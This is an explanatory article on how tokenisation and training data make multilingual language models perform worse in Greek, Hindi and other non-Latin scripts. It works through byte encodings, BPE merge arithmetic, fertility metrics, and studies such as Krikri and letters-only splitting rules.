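# Why multilingual language models do worse in languages not written in the Latin alphabet

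## How text is cut into tokens and how languages are compared

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages to predict how a text continues. The same model can answer questions in English, Greek, Hindi, Thai and Japanese, but rarely equally well in all of them. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) survey the research in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and report that models regularly do better in languages with plenty of training text, and in languages similar to those, than in languages that have little text or are less similar. They attribute most of the difference to how developers build the models, and much less to some languages being harder to learn. One design choice they blame is how the system cuts text into pieces before the network receives it.

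Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or part of a character. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text using a fixed vocabulary, which developers derive from sample text before they train the model. Nearly all current models use subword tokenisation, which keeps frequent words whole and cuts rarer ones into pieces. Which words count as frequent depends on the sample text, which is usually mostly English.

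### Characters, code points and bytes

A computer stores text as numbers. Unicode, the standard behind almost all modern text, has room for 1,114,112 of these numbers, called code points. They are written in hexadecimal after the prefix "U+". The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* warns that what a reader sees as one character may be stored as several code points.

A second standard, UTF-8, turns code points into bytes. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) assigns one byte to code points up to U+007F, two to those up to U+07FF, three to those up to U+FFFF, and four to the rest. English letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte because the designers wanted older English-only files to remain valid. Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters take two bytes. Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Thai and nearly all everyday Japanese characters take three.

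The English word "and" and its Greek equivalent, και, both have three letters, but UTF-8 stores "and" in three bytes (61 6E 64) and και in six (CE BA CE B1 CE B9). The Greek letter κ is U+03BA, or 01110111010 as an eleven-digit binary number. UTF-8 places the first five digits after the marker 110 and the other six after the marker 10, which gives 11001110 10111010, or CE BA in hexadecimal. By the same rule, α becomes CE B1 and ι becomes CE B9. Half of the Greek word's bytes are therefore CE, which only narrows each character down to one stretch of the Greek alphabet.

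A script that uses more bytes per character does not always need more bytes to express the same idea. Yergeau's example, 日本語 ("the Japanese language"), takes nine bytes, while the English word "Japanese" takes eight. Hindi and Thai do need more, because each character takes three bytes but stands for a single sound, much as a Latin letter does. Shani and colleagues use the term "byte premium" to describe how the same number of bytes holds less content in some languages than in others.

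### Four kinds of writing system

Comrie, in *Writing Systems*, classifies scripts by the unit of language that a basic sign represents. Four kinds matter for the languages discussed here.

| Kind | What a basic sign represents | Examples | Bytes per character | Spaces between words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A consonant or a vowel | English, Greek | 1 (English), 2 (Greek) | Yes |
| Consonant script | A consonant; readers mostly supply the vowels | Hebrew, Arabic | 2 | Yes |
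| Abugida | A consonant, with attached signs for most vowels | Hindi, Thai | 3 | Hindi yes, Thai no |
| Mixed script | A meaningful word part, or a syllable | Japanese | 3 | No |

In a consonant script, one spelling can stand for several words. Comrie gives the example of the Hebrew letter sequence p–h, which can be read as *po* ("here") or *pe* ("mouth"). Japanese uses characters of Chinese origin for nouns and verb roots and syllable signs for grammatical endings, often in the same word.

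Comrie calls the abugida an "alphasyllabic" script. The vowel sign may stand above, below, before or after its consonant. The Thai syllable มิ (*mi*) looks like one character but consists of two code points and six bytes. Many of these vowel signs, including all the attached ones in Hindi, are combining marks, as defined in the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms*. A combining mark attaches to the character before it, and Unicode classifies it separately from letters.

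### Byte-pair encoding

The most common way to learn a subword vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that translation systems could handle words that were not in their training data. BPE starts with the distinct characters in a sample of text. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and adds that unit to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen by the developer, which equals the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.

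Sennrich and colleagues demonstrate the method on a toy corpus in which *low* occurs five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. Suppose the corpus also contains the Greek word *και* once. If we ignore their end-of-word marker, the five words use thirteen different characters, ten Latin and three Greek, so a vocabulary of 20 has room for seven merges.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Vocabulary size |
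|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 14 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 15 |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | 16 |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | 17 |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne | 18 |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new | 19 |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest | 20 |

When pairs tie, as "es" and "st" do at the start, the program merges the one it finds first. *Low* and *newest* are now single tokens, *lower* is low + e + r, and *widest* is w + i + d + est. The sixteen English words take 29 tokens, or 1.8 each. The Greek word still takes three, one for each letter. A slightly larger vocabulary would not reduce that number, because the next five merges complete *widest* and *lower*. The thirteenth merge overall is the first to join two Greek letters.

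To cut new text, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. *Lowest*, which never occurs in the corpus, becomes low + est. Merges learned from English also help with French and German, which share its letters and many of its letter sequences, but not with Greek, which has a different alphabet. Sennrich and colleagues had this problem with Russian. To make the merges consistent between English and Russian, they rewrote the Russian words in Latin letters, learned merges from the combined vocabulary, and converted those merges back into Cyrillic.

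Real training text can be nearly as lopsided as the toy corpus. In *TokEval*, a suite of tokeniser tests, Meister (2026) put together a 25-gigabyte text mixture meant to reflect common practice. English web pages make up 36.9% of its bytes, Japanese 0.8%, Greek 0.4%, Thai 0.3% and Hindi 0.1%. When BPE runs on raw counts from a sample like this, a fairly common Greek word competes with quite rare English words for a place in the vocabulary.

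Some characters do not appear in the sample at all. Byte-level BPE can still encode them, because it starts from the 256 possible bytes. Starting from every Unicode character would use up some 130,000 entries before the first merge, as Shani and colleagues point out, which is about the size of a whole vocabulary in many current models. With byte-level BPE, however, a word with more bytes needs more merges to become one token. "And" needs two. Its Greek equivalent, Και, needs five, three of which only put its letters back together, although other Greek words can reuse those three. A single Hindi or Thai character needs two merges, and until then it is split into fragments.

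Whether a tokeniser can encode every text depends on its implementation. Three of the tokenisers that Meister trained on English alone had only 224 of the 256 possible bytes in their vocabularies, because the training program added only bytes that occurred in its sample. These tokenisers delete the other 32 bytes from their input without warning.

### Splitting rules and SentencePiece

Before running BPE, most tokenisers split the text by fixed rules. This step is called pre-tokenisation, and BPE cannot merge across the splits. Sennrich and colleagues kept merges within words for speed, because the program can then process each distinct word once and weight it by its frequency. This restriction also means that no token can be longer than one pre-tokenised piece.

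The rules are patterns over characters, and many were clearly written with English in mind. According to Meister, the pattern used for OpenAI's GPT-4o has a special case for English contractions such as *'s* and *'re*, and splits joined-up programming names at their capital letters. A pattern that treats a word as an unbroken run of letters works for English and Greek but cuts Hindi words at their vowel signs, which are marks, not letters. Japanese is written without the spaces that such patterns rely on.

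*SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) removed pre-tokenisation, the step that splits text into words before it is cut into tokens. The program learns from raw sentences, so Japanese needs no separate word-splitting program. It replaces each space with a visible symbol and treats that symbol like any other character, so "Hello world." may become Hello + ▁wor + ld + "." and the original spacing can always be recovered. Kudo and Richardson tested this on translation between English and Japanese with 440,000 sentences of Wikipedia text, scoring the output by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Into Japanese, the system scored 21.6 without pre-tokenisation and 20.9 with it. Into English, it scored 29.6 without and 29.9 with, a difference they did not find significant. One language pair is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result shows that a system can work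 without a word splitter in the case where people had thought it most necessary.

SentencePiece can learn its vocabulary by BPE or by a "unigram" model, the default, which assigns a probability to every token. With the unigram model, it splits a text by choosing the most probable of all the token sequences that could form it. *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022) notes that dictionary-based word splitters for Japanese already worked this way.

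SentencePiece's vocabulary consists of characters and longer strings, so it normally turns a character missing from the vocabulary into a single "unknown" token. An option called byte fallback instead replaces the character with its UTF-8 bytes, one token for each. Unlike the bytes in byte-level BPE, these bytes never merge into longer tokens, so a Devanagari letter missing from the vocabulary always takes three tokens, however common it is in the user's text.

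### From tokens to an answer

Each token has a number that selects one row in a table. The row is a vector, a list of values that training adjusts. In Meister's test models, each row holds 1,536 values, and the table accounts for 197 million of the model's 1.27 billion parameters. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, in which each position draws on information from the positions before it. To produce an answer, the model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, selects one as the next token, appends it and repeats. Search engines and similar systems instead need a single vector for a whole sentence, called a sentence embedding. They get it by combining the vectors of the sentence's tokens, often by averaging them (mean pooling). In both cases, the way the text is cut into tokens determines which vectors the network starts from. The Greek word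 και has its own row if it is one token, but if it is cut into six bytes, the layers must build its meaning from rows it shares with thousands of other Greek words.

### Measuring the cut

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. With the toy vocabulary above, the text "lower newest low" takes 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 tokens for three words, a fertility of 1.67. A fertility of 1 means every word stays whole.

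Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, depends on how words are counted, and there is no agreed way to count them in a script without spaces. Comrie cites the Japanese sentence 人が犬を見た ("The man saw the dog"), which has six characters. If a tokeniser makes each character a token, counting words by spaces gives one word and a fertility of 6. Counting the verb and its past-tense ending together gives five words and a fertility of 1.2. Some word splitters separate the ending, which gives six words and a fertility of 1. The same problem affects averages over many languages. On web documents in 31 languages, one of Meister's tokenisers has a mean fertility of 4.36 with a standard deviation of 11.3, most likely because a "word" of Thai, Chinese or Japanese can be an entire clause.

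One substitute is the number of tokens per 100 characters. It is well defined for every language and can be used to compare two tokenisers on the same Japanese text, but it is misleading across scripts. Suppose "The man saw the dog" takes five tokens for its 19 characters, and the equivalent Japanese sentence takes six tokens for six characters. English then needs 26 tokens per 100 characters and Japanese needs 100, nearly four times as many, even though the Japanese sentence uses only one more token to express the same meaning.

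It is therefore better to compare tokens per parallel sentence, meaning a sentence with the same content in each language. Dividing the count for one language by the count for its English equivalent gives the tokenisation premium, here 6/5 = 1.2. With a premium of 3, a text would cost three times as much as its English equivalent on a service that charges by the token, and would use up three times as much of any length limit set in tokens.

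Parallel sentences usually come from FLORES-200, a collection of about 3,000 sentences from English Wikimedia pages that professionals translated into about 200 languages. Meister uses its successor, FLORES+. Because the content is the same in every language, differences in token count reflect the language, its script and the tokeniser. They also reflect the translators, who may write at greater length than someone composing freely in Greek or Thai.

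Token counts measure the input only. How well a model predicts text is a separate matter, and bits per byte measures it in a way that allows comparison between tokenisers. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and convert it to bits with −log₂. Then add up the bits and divide by the number of UTF-8 bytes in the text:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token) / number of bytes

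A lower number of bits per byte is better. Suppose one model splits και ("and") into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which makes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits. Another model has και as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, which is also 4 bits. The second model looks three times worse per token, but both correctly score 4/6 = 0.67 per byte, because και takes six bytes. Dividing by bytes is misleading when comparing languages. A model that gives the English word "and" a probability of 1/16 also uses 4 bits, but the word takes only three bytes, so the model scores 1.33, twice the Greek figure for the same uncertainty. Bits per byte can therefore be used to rank models and tokenisers within Greek, but not to establish whether a model is better at Greek than at English.

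### What TokEval measures

Meister summarizes the inequality between languages in one number with the Gini coefficient, a measure from income statistics. Let *cᵢ* be language *i*'s average number of tokens per parallel sentence, *n* the number of languages and μ the mean of all the *cᵢ* values. The coefficient is the sum of |cᵢ − cⱼ| over all ordered pairs of languages, divided by 2n²μ. It is zero when every language averages the same number of tokens per sentence. For two languages that average 20 and 60 tokens per sentence, it is 80/320 = 0.25.

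Meister trained 44 tokenisers, each with a vocabulary of about 128,000, added those of Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo, and trained a language model with each, keeping everything but the tokeniser the same. The table gives averages over English and 30 other languages. "Split characters" is the share of multi-byte characters whose bytes fall in more than one token.

| Tokeniser | Fertility | Gini | Split characters | Bits per byte |
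|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE, English sample | 9.57 | 0.269 | 28.7% | 1.201 |
| BPE, multilingual sample in proportion to available text | 4.34 | 0.128 | 3.1% | 1.161 |
| BPE, multilingual sample with equal weights | 4.07 | 0.050 | 1.5% | 1.172 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 3.99 | 0.017 | 1.5% | 1.186 |
| Llama 3 | 5.26 | 0.238 | 13.7% | 1.173 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 4.78 | 0.100 | 0.8% | 1.173 |

The first three rows use the same algorithm, splitting rule and vocabulary size, so the fall in the Gini coefficient from 0.269 to 0.050 comes from the sample alone. Parity-aware BPE, a variant that favours merges for the languages it compresses worst, removes most of the remaining inequality. Llama 3's tokeniser is much closer to the English-only one than to any of the others.

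The ranking depends heavily on the unit of length. When Meister computed the same coefficient per byte on ordinary web pages, the English-only tokeniser, the least fair in the table, scored 0.140, and the parity-aware one, the fairest, scored 0.146, which made it appear slightly less fair. Counting per byte brings the encoding differences between scripts back into the measure, and the web pages are not translations of one another. Meister considers the parallel-sentence figure more representative, and the arithmetic above supports that.

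Within any one language, models tend to predict text less well when their tokeniser cuts words into more pieces: a rise of one standard deviation in fertility goes with 0.018 more bits per byte. But the last column shows that the parity-aware tokeniser goes with worse prediction than the BPE tokeniser whose sample followed the supply of text, even though the parity-aware tokeniser has the lowest fertility and the lowest Gini coefficient in the table. Meister's suggested explanation, which remains untested, is that a fairer vocabulary holds more entries for languages that the model's training text hardly contains, and those tokens come up so seldom that their vectors barely improve.

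## Greek: an alphabet with few entries in the vocabulary

Greek has an alphabet and puts spaces between words, so a splitting rule that looks for unbroken runs of letters suits it as well as it suits English. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tested such a rule on parallel text in 26 languages. The rule cut Latin and Cyrillic text into exactly as many pieces as one that also allows for vowel signs. Greek belongs with these scripts because every character in an ordinary Greek word is a letter. Its difficulty comes almost entirely from having few entries in the vocabulary.

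### Five letters, ten bytes

The word γνώμη (*gnómi*, "opinion") has five letters of two bytes each (CE B3, CE BD, CF 8E, CE BC and CE B7). Byte-level BPE needs nine merges to turn these ten bytes into one token, five to assemble the letters and four to join them. The English word "opinion" has seven bytes and needs six. French and Swedish spell it the same way, so text in those languages adds to its count, while γνώμη appears only in Greek text.

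Greek grammar also divides a word's count among several forms. The genitive of γνώμη is γνώμης, and the plural is γνώμες. In the genitive plural, γνωμών, the accent moves to the last syllable. This changes the third letter from ώ (CF 8E) to ω (CF 89), so a merge learned from γνώμη does not apply there.

| How the tokeniser cuts the word | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Into bytes, with no Greek merges | CE, B3, CE, BD, CF, 8E, CE, BC, CE, B7 | 10 |
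| Into letters | γ, ν, ώ, μ, η | 5 |
| Multilingual BERT, which drops the accent | γ, ν, ωμη | 3 |
| GREEK-BERT, which also drops the accent | γνωμη | 1 |

Greek has a word-splitting problem only when an accented letter is stored as two characters. Unicode allows ώ, for example, to be stored as ω followed by a combining accent. The word looks the same on screen but now takes twelve bytes, and a rule that matches only letters splits it at the accent. Developers can prevent this by first converting text to the single-character form, as Regmi and colleagues do in their experiments.

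### GREEK-BERT and the multilingual models of 2020

The last two rows of the table come from *GREEK-BERT* (Koutsikakis, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2020). BERT models read and classify text but do not write it. Google's multilingual BERT covered 100 languages, and 1,208 of the 110,000 entries in its vocabulary were Greek, about 1%. XLM-R, a later model that also covered 100 languages, had 4,862 Greek entries out of 250,000, about 2%.

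Greek cannot use English vocabulary entries as French does, so one percent of the vocabulary is a small share even for one language in a hundred. Koutsikakis and colleagues attribute this small share mainly to the alphabet.

"GREEK-BERT: The Greeks Visiting Sesame Street" compares multilingual models with a BERT trained only on Greek, using 29 gigabytes of text and a vocabulary of 35,000 entries. The models were tested on labelling each word's part of speech, finding the names of people, places and organisations, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

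| Model | Greek entries | Tokens per word | Word classes | Names | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT (uncased) | 1,208 | 2.22–2.43 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 73.9 |
| XLM-R | 4,862 | 1.64–1.92 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 77.3 |
| GREEK-BERT | 35,000 | 1.23–1.35 | 98.1 | 85.7 | 78.6 |

Fragmentation made almost no difference to how well the models identified word classes. A Greek word's ending usually shows its class, and the last token is often the ending, as when ανησυχιες ("worries", without its accent) becomes ανησυχ + ιες. On the two harder tasks, the models that split words least did best. Koutsikakis and colleagues suspected that a model has trouble reassembling a word from many meaningless pieces. Multilingual BERT splits κατηγορουμενος ("accused") into six pieces, and only the last, μενος, is a recognisable ending.

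That explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not separate it from other differences between the models. GREEK-BERT was trained only on Greek, and XLM-R had both more training text and more Greek vocabulary entries than multilingual BERT. GREEK-BERT's 0.9-point lead over XLM-R in finding names is also smaller than the variation between training runs. Older kinds of model in the comparison read whole words and so had no fragments to reassemble, yet they scored well below multilingual BERT, with 76.4 on names and 68.5 on inference.

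GREEK-BERT's token count is low partly because the model removes accents, which turns πότε ("when?") and ποτέ ("never") into the same word. The version of multilingual BERT that keeps accents and capitals uses about 0.2 more tokens per word than the version in the table.

### Krikri: adding 21,000 Greek tokens to Llama

Training a Greek model as large as current models from scratch is expensive. The alternative is to add tokens for one language to an existing model and continue training it. Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Krikri* at the Athena Research Center in Athens, starting from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

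They added 20,992 tokens to a vocabulary of 128,000. They added tokens for five kinds of text in turn, continuing with each until its fertility (the average number of tokens per word) stopped falling much.

| Kind of text | Tokens added | Fertility before | Fertility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 15,000 | 2.65 | 1.59 |
| Legal | 4,000 | 2.82 | 1.54 |
| Scientific | 1,000 | 2.91 | 1.73 |
| Literature | 500 | 2.90 | 1.89 |
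| Ancient Greek | 492 | 3.77 | 2.15 |

On a separate Greek sample of about two million words, fertility fell 40%, from 2.73 to 1.65. English fertility stayed at 1.33 because the developers kept all the old entries and tokens made of Greek letters never match English text. Adding entries avoids a trade-off that arises in a vocabulary of fixed size. When Regmi and colleagues fixed the splitting of Nepali words in such a vocabulary, Nepali tokens replaced some English ones and English fertility rose by 2.1%.

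Developers can choose the new tokens by copying them from a separately trained tokeniser or by continuing to train the old tokeniser on text in the new language. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), continued training gave Llama 3's extended tokeniser 4 to 5% better compression of Ukrainian text than copying did.

A new token has no trained vector, so Roussis and colleagues set each one's starting vector to the average of the vectors for the pieces that the old tokeniser would have produced. If those pieces were γν and ώμη, the vector for γνώμη would start halfway between theirs. They first trained only the new tokens' weights, in both the input table and the output layer, on 5 billion tokens. They froze the rest of the model during this stage, which kept the untrained vectors from disturbing what the model had already learned. They then trained the whole model on 110 billion tokens,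 of which 60% were Greek, 23% English, and the rest translations, mathematics and code. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) follows the same two stages for a broader set of languages.

A short final phase used 3.5 billion tokens of selected high-quality text and 189 million tokens of machine-written questions with worked answers. The table gives averages over six Greek and six English tests. The last two rows show alternative versions of that final phase.

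| Model | Greek | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48.7 | 66.2 |
| After training on 110 billion tokens | 57.4 | 62.2 |
| With selected text | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| With selected text and questions (Krikri) | 59.5 | 67.0 |

On the five tests that exist in both languages, Llama 3.1 averaged 51.7 in Greek and 64.5 in English, while Krikri averaged 60.6 in Greek and 65.6 in English, so the gap shrank from 12.8 points to 5.1. Some of the remaining gap may come from the tests, since four of the five Greek versions are machine translations. The largest gain, from 33.4 to 53.8, was on a set of medical questions that were not translated from English.

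### How much the new tokens contributed

Roussis and colleagues state that more compact text helps a model perform better, but they report no model trained on the same text with the old tokeniser. It is therefore unclear how much of the 10.8-point gain came from the new tokens and how much from the 56.7 billion tokens of Greek text. Some of the gain clearly had nothing to do with tokenisation, since adding the machine-written questions to the final phase raised the Greek average by 1.5 points with the tokeniser unchanged. The medical gain looks at least partly like a gain in knowledge, because the developers gave medical text extra weight in training.

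On a test of following instructions, the chat version of Krikri scored 67.5 in Greek, compared with 45.8 for Llama's chat version. It also scored higher in English, 82.4 compared with 75.1. Both models split English text into the same pieces, so the English improvement must come from training, and the same training probably accounts for part of the Greek improvement.

Meltemi, an earlier Greek model from the same institute, is another reason for caution. It extended Mistral-7B, whose tokeniser used 6.80 tokens per Greek word, splitting words nearly letter by letter. The extension reduced this to 1.52, lower than Krikri's 1.65. Yet Meltemi averaged 47.9 on the Greek tests, slightly below the original Llama 3.1, which uses 2.73 tokens per word. Because Meltemi was built on Mistral rather than Llama, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation, but more efficient tokenisation was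 evidently not enough to put Meltemi ahead.

In *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*, Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2024) trained Llama 2 on 30,000 Greek sentences, with and without adding 100 Greek tokens to its vocabulary. Before this training, the model scored 0.08 for translation from English into Greek, on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Training on the Greek text alone raised the score to 0.21. Adding the new tokens as well gave only 0.13 to 0.17, depending on how the new tokens' vectors were initialised. Summaries also scored lower with the new tokens, at 17 to 20 points against 25 without them. This test favours the old tokeniser, because 30,000 sentences give the new vectors little chance to improve, and 100 tokens shorten Greek text very little.

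Larger experiments in other languages found smaller effects. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) compared Japanese versions of Llama 2 with and without added vocabulary. Adding vocabulary had a minor effect on Japanese ability overall, although it made summarisation 5 to 15% worse. *SambaLingo* (2024) made the same comparison in Arabic, Serbian and Hungarian. For translation from English, the larger vocabulary raised the score from 48.3 to 52.7 in Arabic and from 56.2 to 58.3 in Serbian, but lowered it from 52.7 to 51.8 in Hungarian. *SambaLingo* found no significant effect on accuracy overall and kept the new tokens because they allow text to be encoded in fewer tokens.

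New tokens can lower a model's accuracy until they have had enough training. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) reports that adding tokens with random vectors to XLM-R cut its accuracy on unfamiliar Tigrinya words in a name-finding task from 94.6% to about 87%. Starting the new tokens with averaged vectors instead recovered 0.6 points, and further training raised accuracy to 95.7%. The paper acknowledges that, like the Krikri study, it has no comparison with an unexpanded model given the same extra training.

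These comparisons suggest that most of Krikri's improvement came from its training text. The new tokens may still have helped indirectly, by letting the model train on more text with the same amount of computation. If the 56.7 billion Greek tokens were counted with the new tokeniser, they represent about 34 billion words at 1.65 tokens each. The old tokeniser would have produced about 94 billion tokens from the same words.

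### Greek beside Latin-script languages

Several Latin-script languages also have too few vocabulary entries. The Polish project *PLLuM* (2025) extended the same Llama 3.1 vocabulary from 128,000 to 154,000 entries and, like Krikri, left English fertility unchanged.

Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, tested six tokenisers from 2024 and 2025 models on the same sentences in 25 languages. Greek averaged 3.09 tokens per word, compared with 1.23 for English. Only Maltese, which uses the Latin alphabet, was higher, at 3.10. Finnish was slightly lower than Greek, at 2.99.

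The average number of tokens per Greek word depends heavily on one tokeniser, Qwen3's, which used 5.73, while Llama 4 Maverick's used 2.29. Without Qwen3, the average falls to about 2.56, which is below the averages for Finnish, Hungarian and the Baltic languages. Such differences depend on how many vocabulary entries a tokeniser has for the script, rather than on the total size of its vocabulary. Qwen3 has 151,000 entries and Llama 3.3 has 128,000, yet Qwen3 split one long Ukrainian word into nine pieces and Llama 3.3 split it into four.

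Tokens per word also doesn't account for differences in sentence length. Finnish has no articles and often uses a case ending where Greek uses a separate preposition, so the same sentence has fewer words in Finnish. With equal tokens per word, the Greek sentence would take more tokens.

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of model performance across languages. It tests nine models on 14 dialogue games in the 24 official EU languages and six others. In one game, a model must describe a word without using certain related words. The score, out of 100, combines the share of games a model completes within the rules with how well it plays them. The games measure conversation and reasoning more than the school and professional knowledge covered by tests such as GreekMMLU.

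Czech, Finnish, Hungarian, Romanian and Swedish are reasonable comparisons for Greek because they are also mid-sized European languages with a moderate presence on the web. The fertility figures in this table come from Ovcharov and the scores from Hakimov and colleagues.

| Language | Tokens per word | Average of nine models | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 61.9 | 91.8 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
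| Swedish | 1.91 | 59.4 | 87.8 | 65.2 | 51.3 |
| **Greek** | 3.09 | 56.4 | 91.4 | 69.9 | 34.7 |
| Czech | 2.28 | 56.2 | 90.6 | 60.1 | 41.8 |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 56.2 | 93.6 | 61.1 | 43.4 |
| Hungarian | 2.71 | 52.1 | 81.1 | 63.4 | 40.1 |
| Romanian | 1.92 | 50.6 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 36.0 |

On this evidence, Greek does not score lower than Latin-script languages with similar resources. It is level with Czech and Finnish and three points behind Swedish. Its lead over Romanian and Hungarian is less meaningful, because some games seem to have parsed valid answers incorrectly. In a game about what to throw out of a sinking balloon, GPT-5.4 scored 7 in Romanian and at least 93 in every other language. Native speakers checked the Greek version. Each model played only once in each language, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

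The models differ widely, which the average doesn't show. Greek scores are above the mean of the five comparison languages in five of the nine models and below it in four, by as much as 7.8 points in Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.4 does almost as well in Greek as in English, although its tokeniser splits Greek words into about twice as many pieces. Scores rise with the amount of web text in a language among the seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (a rank correlation of 0.72), but the two commercial models show no such relation.

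Hakimov and colleagues regard high fertility as a symptom of scarce text, not a cause of poor performance. They did not vary the tokeniser to test this, but three of the models they tested, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and Apertus, share a tokeniser and so split Greek text identically. Mistral's Greek score is 64% of its English score, Nemotron's is 75% and Apertus's is 89%, though Apertus scores so low in both languages that its ratio is unreliable. Because the tokeniser is the same, the difference between Mistral and Nemotron must come from the models themselves, their training or chance variation between runs.

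## Hindi: words cut at their vowel signs

Hindi and Greek both separate words with spaces, but many tokenisers cut Hindi words apart before BPE starts, which they don't do to Greek words. They do this because they apply a splitting rule that suits English. BPE cannot merge across those cuts, so adding Hindi to the training text does not repair them.

### How Devanagari writes vowels

In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, Nepali and Marathi, every consonant letter includes a short *a*, so क stands for *ka*. For any other vowel, the writer attaches a sign to the letter: कि is *ki*, के is *ke* and को is *ko*. Another sign, the virama, removes the vowel, so क् is a plain *k*. Vowels also have their own letters, such as इ (*i*), used mainly at the start of a word.

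Unicode classes the consonants and independent vowels as letters (category L) and the attached signs, including the virama, as marks (category M). Regmi and colleagues consider this classification correct, since a vowel sign is not an independent letter. The fault lies in software that treats only letters as parts of a word.

The Hindi name of the language, हिन्दी (*hindī*), has three letters and three marks.

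| Character | Sound | Unicode category | Code point | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ह | h | Letter | U+0939 | E0 A4 B9 |
| ◌ि | i | Mark | U+093F | E0 A4 BF |
| न | n | Letter | U+0928 | E0 A4 A8 |
| ◌् | (no vowel) | Mark | U+094D | E0 A5 8D |
| द | d | Letter | U+0926 | E0 A4 A6 |
| ◌ी | ī | Mark | U+0940 | E0 A5 80 |

Each character takes three bytes, so the word takes 18. A reader sees the sign for short *i* to the left of ह, but Unicode stores it after ह, in the order of pronunciation.

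### The letters-only rule

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, popularised a pattern that divides text into runs of letters, runs of digits and runs of other visible characters. In its notation, `\p{L}+` means "one or more letters". In हिन्दी, the first run of letters is just ह, because the next character is a mark, which becomes a separate piece. The same happens with the other two letters and their marks, so the pattern splits the word into six pieces, while it keeps the English word "Hindi" whole. The pattern `[\p{L}\p{M}]+`, "one or more letters or marks", would keep हिन्दी whole too.

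Turning 18 bytes into a single token takes 17 merges. Twelve of them build the six characters from their bytes. The letters-only rule allows these but blocks the other five, which join the characters to one another.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 use a later pattern that lets a run of letters start with one character that is not a letter. This reduces हिन्दी to four pieces, ह, िन, ्द and ी, but it puts the vowel of *hi* in the same piece as the *n* that follows. *Egalitarian Language Representation in Language Models* (Velayuthan and Sarveswaran, 2024) gives नमस्ते ("hello") as another example. GPT-2's pattern cuts it into नमस, ्, त and े, and the GPT-4 pattern cuts it into नमस, ्त and े. A rule that splits only at spaces and punctuation leaves it whole.

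*Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) notes that developers adopted the earlier patterns with little empirical justification. OpenAI corrected the fault in o200k, the tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o, whose pattern allows marks within words.

### A floor under the token count

Regmi and colleagues came across the problem while building an English–Nepali tokeniser that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed that its training data contained too little Nepali, so they retrained it with more, but the number of tokens per word did not change.

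Their explanation is a short proof. Let *P* be the number of pieces into which the splitting rule cuts a text, and *T* the number of tokens that BPE finally produces. BPE starts with at least one unit in every piece. Merging can reduce a piece to a single token but not to zero, and it can never join two pieces. Therefore

T ≥ P

for any vocabulary size, any training text and any number of merges.

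Calculating the floor requires no training, since a program only has to apply the pattern to a text and count the pieces. On the FLORES-200 translations, Hindi has a floor of 3.30 tokens per word under the letters-only rule and 1.12 when the rule also allows marks. The second figure is above 1 because punctuation forms separate pieces. Nepali, which uses the same script but has longer words with more signs, has floors of 4.67 and 1.14. All 17 abugidas in the test have the problem, and it is worst in Thai.

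Hebrew and Arabic avoid this problem only because ordinary modern text leaves out most vowels. Scripture, poetry, dictionaries and teaching materials often include them as marks. On a sample sentence with its vowel marks restored, the letters-only rule produced 6.1 times as many pieces as the corrected rule in Hebrew and 6.5 times as many in Arabic. A developer who tests a tokeniser only on news articles would miss this problem.

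To separate the rule's effect from that of a shortage of text, Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenisers on text that was between 5% and 95% Nepali. Each tokeniser had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and was trained on 2,000 megabytes of text.

| Nepali share of training text | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per Nepali word, letters only | 4.84 | 4.79 | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.76 |
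| Tokens per Nepali word, letters and marks | 1.97 | 1.70 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.47 |

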